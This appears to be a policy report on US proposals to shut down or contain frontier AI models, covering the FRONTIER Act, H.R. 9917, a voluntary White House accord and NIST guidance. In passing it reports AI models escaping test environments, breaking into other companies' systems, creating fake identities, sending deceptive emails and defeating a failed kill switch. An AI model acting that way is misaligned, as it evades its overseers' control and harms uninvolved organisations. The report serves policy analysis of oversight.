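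On the morning of the attempt, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Kennedy as saying that an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the lame duck too. Afterwards, he said there was "no appetite in my caucus" to regulate AI, according to a Fox News report carried by WFMD, *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

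### The shutdown power in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is mainly about transparency and audits. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as H.R. 9917. By early September it had six sponsors, three from each party, and was before the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

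Section 8 of the bill, however, contains a shutdown power that is in some ways broader than Lieu's. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same figure as in the Biden order. The secretary could issue an order to any company that has trained or started to train such a model, whatever its revenue.

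A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
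- evading the control of the developer or a user

Commerce could therefore act before anyone was hurt, while H.R. 9917 lets DHS do so only if the model has already concealed something or escaped control. The word "imminent" may restrain Commerce less than it seems to, because the Commerce bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A secretary could argue that a present risk qualifies even if the disaster itself is years away. A court might insist on more urgency, but the drafters could settle the point by requiring the harm itself to be near.

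The section would also handle the Hugging Face breach better than H.R. 9917 would. It has no general exclusion for structured testing and covers internal use, so OpenAI's research prototype would not have been exempt for having no customers. Commerce would still have had to find a material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Agents that could break out of a test and take over another company's servers might have met that standard, although the breach itself caused nothing close to that much harm.

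### How long an order could last

Commerce would start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, Commerce would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, at which Commerce would have to show adequate evidence. Commerce would have to decide within 30 days of the request.

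If Commerce served a provisional order on March 1 and the developer asked for a hearing on March 11, Commerce would have until April 10 to decide. The provisional order would lapse on April 15, after 45 days. To keep the model off, Commerce would have to issue a final order by then, with a written finding and its factual basis. The final order would last 90 days, until July 14, and Commerce could renew it only with a new finding.

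Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and Commerce would have to lift it once the developer met them. Neither the June letter to Anthropic nor H.R. 9917 contains such a rule. The rule would give engineers conditions to work toward, but the secretary would write them for each case and could make them vague.

Court review is weaker than in Lieu's bill. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could hear a challenge to a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one. Under section 8, Commerce could have imposed and withdrawn the June restriction on Anthropic, which lasted 18 days, without having to defend its evidence to a judge.

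The bill also provides for a technical assessment, but only if the secretary has already published methods for making one, and Section 8 does not require the secretary to do so. Even with published methods, a provisional order could be issued without an assessment.

### Copies, cloud companies and containment

An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. That would probably include a cloud company serving the model under contract with the developer. Under H.R. 9917, reaching that company might require a second order. The order would also normally cover modified versions of the model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It probably would not reach someone who had downloaded published weights and had no dealings with the developer.

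The fine for violating an order could reach $10 million a day, half the maximum in H.R. 9917. Anyone who willfully violated an order could also go to prison for up to 10 years, whereas Lieu's bill has no criminal penalty. An executive might ignore a fine smaller than a day's revenue but would take a prison term seriously.

The FRONTIER Act would not require developers to maintain a shutdown capability. Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers, among other things, protecting model weights from theft and responding to safety incidents. The framework would not have to cover isolating test machines or stopping a model within a set time. Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted it to include containment language.

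Commerce could still impose containment through an order. Section 8 allows a restriction to depend on "specified safeguards or security measures", so the secretary could bar a company from running a model internally except on machines without internet access. This is the closest any of these bills comes to a binding containment requirement. Such an order would apply to one company at a time, and only after Commerce had identified an imminent danger.

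### An exclusive power

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an attempt to do so by any other means. This limit seems aimed at episodes like the one in June, and it addresses a gap in H.R. 9917, which does not change Commerce's export powers.

The protection depends on the reason the government gives. Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence agencies would use Anthropic's models. A future secretary could cite the same risk, say nothing about catastrophe, and argue that section 8 did not apply. Anthropic could answer that fear of a cyber weapon was a substantial part of the real reason. A court would then have to decide which account to believe.

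Congress would also have to reconcile the two House bills if it wanted both. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8. Unless Congress added that reference to Lieu's bill, a developer could argue that a DHS shutdown order issued to prevent a catastrophe was unenforceable.

Another weakness is that Commerce could raise the bill's computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, those models will fall outside section 8 until Congress amends it.

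### Testing, reporting and prohibition

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing. It dates from September 2025 and has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A developer could not deploy an advanced system without taking part in the program, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The department would evaluate the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including loss of control. But the bill apparently doesn't require a system to pass the tests, so a developer could still deploy one that did badly.

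A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before release. Developers would pay at least $100,000 for each day that a model stayed available in violation, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The agency could delay a release but not block it, and the fine is trivial for a large developer. The bill's definition of a frontier model is unusual. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) uses no computing threshold and covers any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. This definition would cover a small but dangerous model that the FRONTIER Act would miss, but developers would have more trouble knowing in advance whether they were covered.

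Trahan has defended her choice of the Commerce Department by arguing that the public could see its work, while a program inside the national security agencies would stay hidden. The June letter does little to support her argument, because Commerce never published it. Her bill would require Commerce to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, which a House Republican introduced in June, would require developers of advanced systems to report serious safety failures and cybersecurity breaches to the federal government (PYMNTS, *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents*, 2026). It would not give anyone the power to stop a model, but the reports could help an official decide when to use some other power.

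The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go furthest, by banning artificial superintelligence and temporarily pausing advanced AI development. It would apply without an official first identifying a dangerous model, but it would need a definition of superintelligence that an inspector could apply to a model still in training. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that none of the three bills, this one, Kennedy's and Hawley's, had a timetable for a vote. A pause has more support outside Congress. In a September poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier, half of US adults said that AI development should pause.

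### The fight over state laws

The main obstacle to a broad federal law has been its effect on state laws. Under preemption, a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more than the federal law does, or a floor, which lets them require more but not less. If a federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident and a state law gave them three, a ceiling would override the state's deadline, while a floor would leave it in place.

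President Trump has wanted a single national rule for AI. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed Commerce to list the state laws it considered burdensome, and put some states' broadband funding at risk. The order could not override state laws by itself, and Lieu's office said the next day that only Congress could create a framework that would override them. Lieu later cosponsored a bill to repeal the order, announced in *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (Senator Schatz's office).

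In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws on the liability of AI developers and to avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal scholar Charlie Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption made it worse than no law.

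The FRONTIER Act replaced that draft in July. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. These areas are narrower than those in the June draft, but the bill drops the draft's three-year limit. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, praised the bill's uniform standards in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, as an alternative to fifty sets of state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports H.R. 9917, said in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) that the bill had improved but still needed "critical changes".

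On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would displace only state laws that protect people less than it does. She had not released the text by the end of the month. The wording will matter because courts would have to decide which law is more protective, and that could be difficult if a state law has a shorter reporting deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. The change brings her closer to Lieu, who has said he would reject a federal ceiling on state protections and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

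### What California would have required

No state law in force requires an off switch for frontier models. California came close in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which the bill defined as stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. Companies renting out enough computing power to train such a model would have needed a way to shut down the customer's resources.

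That definition is more exact than anything in H.R. 9917. It also settled the problem of published weights by excluding copies that the developer does not control. But it set no time limit beyond "promptly" and included no method for testing the switch. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than the risk of their uses, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

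A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois lawmakers passed a related transparency bill, SB 315, in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The sponsors' July *Section-by-Section Summary* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) lists all three as targets of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause.

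Replacing these laws would not weaken every protection. California law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, while the FRONTIER Act has no such condition. The federal definition therefore better fits OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which hurt no one.

The July preemption clause covers state requirements for disclosures, audits and incident reports, but not a requirement to build an off switch. If California passed the shutdown part of SB 1047 again, the clause would apparently leave it standing. A developer could still argue that the state requirement conflicted with the federal scheme, but that argument would lack clear support in the text. The broader June draft would probably have blocked such a law for three years.

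### The next Congress and the president

Democrats won control of both chambers in November, so in January they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Paul will lose his chairmanship, and Lieu will help set the House agenda. Both changes improve the odds of a kill switch bill passing the House in 2027. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the bill will still need Republican votes.

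Four Republicans, Moran, Kennedy, Hawley and Obernolte, have each put their names to a bill. Their leaders were less interested in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves. John Thune, then the Senate majority leader, was working on a separate bill with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar but was unsure it would advance.

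Trump is a larger obstacle to a law. Giella reported that before the midterms he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. In September he called the alarm about AI a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He added that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. His administration then chose a voluntary accord with the industry.

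A president who believes he already has enough power has little reason to sign H.R. 9917. He has a stronger reason to veto the FRONTIER Act, because section 8 would take away some of the discretion his administration used in June. The November revision makes his signature even less likely. Its federal floor may win over Democrats who opposed the July text, but it gives up the uniform national rule the White House has wanted since 2025.

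Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, and it has overridden Trump once, on the defense authorization bill in January 2021. A short shutdown clause in the next defense bill is therefore more promising than a separate law. A clause requiring large developers to maintain and test an off switch would have the best chance, since Kennedy and Lieu both support that requirement. They disagree about the power to order the switch's use, and Trump's view of his existing powers makes that power harder to enact than the requirement before he leaves office in 2029.

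## White House orders and voluntary agreements, 2025 to December 2026

Since January 2025, President Trump has set policy on frontier models mainly through executive orders and voluntary agreements, none of which gives any official the power to halt a model. In the most recent agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Their first deadlines fall on December 31.

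### The orders and action plan of 2025

Three days after revoking the Biden administration's reporting order, Trump signed an order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". He told agencies to find and undo anything they had done under the Biden order that might hold back American AI, and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, but the order required nothing of developers.

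The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, with three more executive orders, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. One directed agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. The other two sped up data center construction and promoted exports of American AI. Only the procurement order comes close to letting the government stop a model. It lets an agency end a contract if the vendor's model does not comply and charge the vendor for removing the model, but the vendor can keep serving everyone else.

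The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* applies mainly to federal agencies rather than companies. It recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and that agencies prepare for AI incidents as they do for cyberattacks. The law firm Skadden, in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), noted the plan's emphasis on export controls. Less than a year later, Commerce restricted two Anthropic models using its statutory power over exports, which did not depend on the plan.

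Trump's December 2025 order on AI dealt with state laws and gave federal officials no new power over models.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI's agreements with developers began under the Biden administration in August 2024, when its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave government researchers access to major new models before and after release. The researchers try to break a model's safeguards or get it to do something dangerous, and report the results to the developer. The developer decides what to fix and when to release the model.

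In 2025, CAISI researchers tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser on a user's behalf. They found two security flaws. An attacker who combined these with a known trick could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If OpenAI had refused, CAISI could not have ordered it to withdraw the product.

Testing can also cause the harm that testers are looking for. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which does similar work to CAISI, counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.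 The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off some safeguards. It is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

Private testers have had similar trouble. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a test because Irregular, an outside company involved, had misconfigured the test environment. The model then broke into another company's service and made unauthorized changes. An agreement between CAISI and a developer, even one with strict containment rules, would not necessarily cover a contractor like Irregular.

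### The June 2026 order and the unpublished framework

The executive order of June 2, 2026 allows developers to give the government a model for up to 30 days before its release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using benchmarks that may be classified. According to the blog post *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), Trump also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled cybercrime. None of these provisions lets an official block a release.

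Officials took two months to turn the order into a working framework. They presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and several other companies at the White House on August 4, and the companies agreed to it. The administration does not plan to publish the framework.

Nolan pieced together some of the terms from sources and press reports. The framework covers closed-source models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies are expected to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. A mixed group of administration officials, rather than a single agency, then reviews it.

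During the review, the model reportedly has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limited access even for the developer's employees. This is the most specific containment measure in any White House policy of the period, but it lasts 30 days at most and applies only if the developer volunteers. The review also comes late in a model's development. The OpenAI prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model, so OpenAI would have had no reason to submit it yet.

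Suppose a developer submits a model on September 1, and on September 20 the reviewers find that it can disable power grids. Under the reported terms, the developer could still launch it on October 1. Officials would have to persuade the company to wait, or Commerce would have to send another export letter.

That second possibility may make the framework less voluntary than it looks, since a developer that remembers Anthropic's 18 days offline might hesitate to refuse a review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". That description goes too far, because the framework, unlike a license, is not a legal requirement for operating.

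Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the framework's secrecy, arguing that a rulebook does not work if only tech companies know its contents. The secrecy also means that smaller developers may not know whether the framework covers them. It appears to exclude models with published weights, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials.

### The order that renamed AI

On the day he signed the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order does not require agencies to change documents they have already issued and sets no date for the switch, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Some agencies were still using the old term in early December, as Giella found in *Trump's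 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

The order changes no legal definition, because a president can choose the words his agencies use but only Congress can amend a statute. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order defines "super intelligence" using the existing definition of AI in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code. That definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by humans, which includes a bank's fraud filter as well as Claude.

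The law itself may change, because Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Congress enacted a new definition in title 15, it could widen or narrow every law that relies on the current one, including any future shutdown law that used it.

Until then, the main risk is misunderstanding. AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, and the Sanders and Casar bill would ban such systems. An official who read the bill using the executive branch's new vocabulary might think it banned all AI.

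### The accord's four commitments

The accord has one page of text and one page of signatures. Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. It sets out "four layers of controls and auditing" for companies that train and deploy frontier models, as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

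The first commitment is to "robust internal controls", which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described as monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These controls have to cover risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

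That last clause is the accord's only commitment on containment. It followed disclosures by three of the signatories. One of them, Anthropic, had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other companies' systems. The clause describes a result and leaves the method to the company. A developer could try to achieve it by cutting test machines off from the internet or by training its models to behave. The commitment to monitor mentions training and deployment but not the testing in between, which is when the Hugging Face breach happened. A company would have trouble defending that omission in public, but an auditor who read the text literally might not look at test environments.

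The second commitment is to have an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal. The team has no stated power to stop a test, interrupt training or delay a release. This is a serious weakness, because a company might ignore a team that can only report problems. As Basu noted, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

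The third commitment is to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are working. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Desai (2026) pointed out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would probably gain from strict qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions. Under it, a firm could help a developer design its controls and then be paid to judge them. A developer could also hire an auditor to examine only its public chatbot, and get a favorable report while its test network remained open to the internet.

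Under the fourth commitment, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and must ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. The committee could have more authority than the team or the auditor, because a corporate board can overrule its executives and could let the committee block a launch, but the accord does not require the board to grant that power. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who defied him.

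The accord contains no commitment to maintain or test a shutdown capability. It also gives neither the government nor anyone inside the companies an explicit right to stop a release. The companies had a recent reason to address shutdown. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most powerful models in September after one escaped containment and a kill switch failed.

Amazon and Microsoft, which run other developers' models in their data centers, also did not sign, nor did any outside testing company.

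### The deadlines announced on December 3

The accord had no dates. In early October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On December 3, task force officials met the six companies and agreed on five milestones, which Stan listed from the White House statement.

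| Deadline | What each company agreed to | What is undecided or unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop anything |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's qualifications, and when the audit must end |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline may be |
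| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What the standards must contain |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What follows if the committee finds a failure |

The companies will apparently write the minimum standards themselves. The White House called them "minimum internal standards", and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, named no outside author. The signatories agreed in the accord to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may settle on a common text, but they could also produce six different ones. NIST and CAISI have no announced role in approving the standards.

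The standards should cover containment to some extent, since the White House says the controls will monitor models to ensure that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". But monitoring alone does not contain a model, and a company could meet this description with software that alerts its staff after an agent has reached the internet. Even such an alert would have helped OpenAI in July. A stronger standard would also require barriers, such as test machines with no route to the internet, and regular attempts to break through them.

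Each company must hire an auditor a month before it must adopt the standards the auditor will apply. A company might therefore be tempted to ask the auditor to help write them, which would create the conflict of interest that Desai described. The company would also meet its deadline if its board committee met on January 31 with standards adopted that morning and no audit results.

### The accord as policy

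The accord's main advantage is speed. Trump obtained the signatures at a single White House meeting, and the first deadlines come about three months later, while neither of the main House bills has left committee. The companies also know their own systems much better than regulators do. OpenAI's staff needed weeks to work out how their agents had cooperated, and an agency with 90 days to write rules would have known far less.

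David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start" and told reporters that ways to address the technology's risks were "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

In the passage that Rugaber and colleagues quoted, the signatories accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps". By then Congress could see which controls had worked, and companies already paying for audits might welcome a law that made their competitors pay for them too. But if Congress codified only these four steps, the law would require companies to have audits and committee meetings but would not give any official the power to order a shutdown.

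Critics mainly complain that the accord lacks sanctions. Trump called it "morally binding", but TechSpot found no mention of repercussions for a company that breaks it. Companies that do so therefore risk only bad publicity and White House displeasure, which work best on commitments that outsiders can check. The companies will probably hire auditors on time, but they will be under less pressure to make the controls effective.

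Between 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including to test models before release and protect their weights. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies on how well public evidence showed that they had met these commitments. The average score was 53%. For protecting model weights, where outsiders can see very little, it was 17%. Companies may have taken steps that they did not disclose and the public could not verify.

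### Could anyone enforce the promises?

Breaking a promise made to the president could be a deceptive business practice under section 5 of the FTC Act, even though the promise is not a contract with the public. Section 5 lets the FTC act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Companies might object that the accord was addressed to the government. Zuckerberg weakened that defense by saying its purpose was to assure the American public that the technology was trustworthy, as TechSpot reported.

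The FTC has enforced a voluntary scheme this way before. Under Privacy Shield, a US agreement with the European Union, American companies could choose to certify that they followed a set of data protection principles, and the FTC brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part. But Privacy Shield had detailed written principles and a public list of participants. The accord has no comparable detail, so the FTC would have trouble proving that a company's controls were not "robust".

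Some of the promises are precise enough to enforce. If a company announced on December 31 that it had hired an independent auditor that turned out to be its own subsidiary, the FTC would have a good case. A missed board meeting would be much harder to challenge, because the companies promised only to "aim" to hold one.

Even a successful case might not make anyone safer. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under section 5. It usually obtains an order against further deception, and the company faces fines if it breaks that order. A developer could comply by publicly withdrawing from the accord instead of containing its models.

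The FTC might not want to bring such a case anyway. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made its chairman in January 2025, is a vice chair of the task force that set the deadlines. In December 2025 the agency cited the AI Action Plan when it set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. State attorneys general can sue under their own consumer protection laws without White House approval.

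Shareholders may also have a claim for securities fraud if a publicly traded company lies about its safety controls and its share price falls when the truth comes out. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia are all exposed to such suits. Judges often dismiss these suits when the company's statement was vague or merely hopeful, so company lawyers have good reason to keep the January standards general.

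Federal contracts would give the government more leverage. If an agency wrote the accord's commitments into a contract, a supplier that lied about them to get paid could owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. The agency could also require a shutdown test and containment rules in the contract.

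## Federal technical standards on deactivation and containment

Federal agencies have published advice on deactivating AI systems since 2023 and on containing AI agents since October 2026, but private developers do not have to follow it. The most specific federal rules on isolating a computer system are in NIST's SP 800-53 catalog, which is binding on federal agencies. NIST has not finished adapting these rules to AI.

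### The AI Risk Management Framework

In a 2020 law, Congress told NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework* on January 26, 2023. Its intended readers include banks with credit-scoring models as well as frontier developers. The framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each with numbered outcomes for an organization to aim at.

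Under MANAGE 2.4, the outcome on shutdown, an organization should have working mechanisms, and people responsible for using them, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. Superseding a system means bypassing it, for example by switching to a backup.

NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the Playbook that accompanies the framework, lists situations in which deactivation may be necessary, including when risks exceed the organization's tolerance and when monitoring reveals an impending risk that nobody can fix in time. An organization that followed this advice would turn a system off before it caused harm, whereas H.R. 9917 would make DHS wait for an incident.

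The Playbook also suggests keeping backup systems, preserving evidence, investigating the cause of a shutdown and setting criteria for returning a repaired system to service.

Under NIST's framework, an organization should document who has authority over an AI system, but NIST does not specify whether the engineer on duty, an executive or someone else should have the power to deactivate it, and it sets no time limit for doing so. NIST suggests regularly reviewing shutdown procedures and verifying the contingency processes for deactivating systems, but does not describe a test. A company could satisfy the text with a two-page procedure under which a committee meets the next business day to decide whether to shut the system down.

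Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because a hospital's diagnostic software and a public chatbot need different time limits. NIST also never intended the framework as a pass-or-fail test, and its *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist".

A July 2024 supplement on generative AI is slightly more specific. It recommends that organizations set their own criteria for deactivating a system, escalate incidents that meet them to the people with authority, and plan how to tell users that they are losing access.

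NIST is now revising the framework and will update the Playbook afterwards. The 2025 AI Action Plan asked NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those removals do not affect MANAGE 2.4, and there is no public sign that the revision will add a deadline or a test.

### SP 800-53 and the unfinished AI overlays

SP 800-53 contains more than a thousand security and privacy controls for all kinds of computer systems. NIST published the current edition in 2020 and has updated it since. Many controls have blanks for an organization to fill in, such as how often to run a test. NIST groups the controls into low, moderate and high baselines according to how much damage a security failure would do. Federal information security law requires civilian agencies to apply a baseline to their systems.

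Several of the controls would work as shutdown capabilities. PE-10 covers emergency power switches in places such as data centers. An agency must put the switches where authorized staff can reach them and protect them from unauthorized use, a precaution that H.R. 9917 omits for its off switches. AC-17(9), an enhancement to the remote access control, requires the ability to disconnect remote users within a time the organization sets. PE-10 is in the moderate baseline, but AC-17(9) is in none of the three baselines, so an agency has to choose to add it.

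NIST is adapting the catalog to AI by writing "overlays", which select the controls relevant to one technology and explain how to apply them. It started with a concept paper in August 2025. In October 2026, it renamed the project to comply with the president's order on the term "super intelligence". As of October 20, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* listed only the concept paper and one discussion draft.

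In that draft, issued in January for a workshop, NIST (2026) planned to release the first two volumes for public comment by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. The first volume explains the method, and the second covers predictive AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Generative AI and advice for AI developers come next. The volume on agents, which an engineer would need in order to contain one, comes last.

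The January draft covers only predictive AI, but parts of it would also suit agents. Its guidance on AC-6, the control for least privilege, lists AI agents among the identities that should have only the access they need. It suggests giving each training pipeline and inference service its own identity instead of a shared one. If ten agents share a key, revoking it stops all ten, and the logs may not show which one misbehaved.

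The draft also includes automated monitoring and a control against exfiltration, the unauthorized transfer of information out of a system. It lists other candidate controls by name only, including separate test environments, event logging, process isolation and fail-safe procedures. The fail-safe control, SI-17, requires an organization to list the failures it expects and the response to each. Permitted responses include shutting down and doing nothing.

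NIST selected these controls by matching them to known attacks on machine learning systems, such as corrupting the training data. In all those attacks, somebody tries to harm or deceive the model. In July, however, OpenAI's models were the attackers, and they started from inside the network. Controls such as least privilege help in both cases, but an organization that planned only for outside attackers might leave an internal service poorly defended because only its own machines could reach it.

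### Misuse, agents and their identities

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) is guidance for developers on the risk that people will use a model to cause harm or steal its weights. NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, and still called the guidance a draft in October 2026. Protecting weights from theft is a form of containment, and some of the same measures would make it harder for a model to copy itself, but NIST did not design the guidance for a model that escapes a test.

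SP 800-218A, a companion document on secure software development for generative AI, has been final since July 2024. It too focuses on protecting models and their data. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes linking both documents to specific SP 800-53 controls, but only if the agency has the resources.

NIST's work on agents is at an even earlier stage. It asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents, a request that Mondaq's *NIST releases draft framework for AI cybersecurity* described as groundwork for more detailed guidance. In February 2026 it also published a concept paper proposing a demonstration project that would use existing login and authorization standards to identify agents and decide what each may do. In the paper, NIST asked how to apply least privilege when an agent's next action is hard to predict, but it did not provide enough detail for an engineer to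 build anything.

### CISA's advice to critical infrastructure

In December 2025 CISA and several partner agencies published principles for using AI in operational technology, the equipment that runs power plants, water systems and factories. The document is final, voluntary and addressed to the owners and operators of that equipment. The agencies advise them to keep people responsible for safety decisions and to include fail-safes so that essential operations continue if the AI stops. The agencies also favor sending data out to an AI system over letting the system connect inward to the controls.

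A utility that followed this advice could keep its plant running after losing an AI model. Officials could then order the shutdown of a widely used model with less risk of causing blackouts. NIST is also planning a version of its risk framework for critical infrastructure, but as of April 2026 it had published only a concept note.

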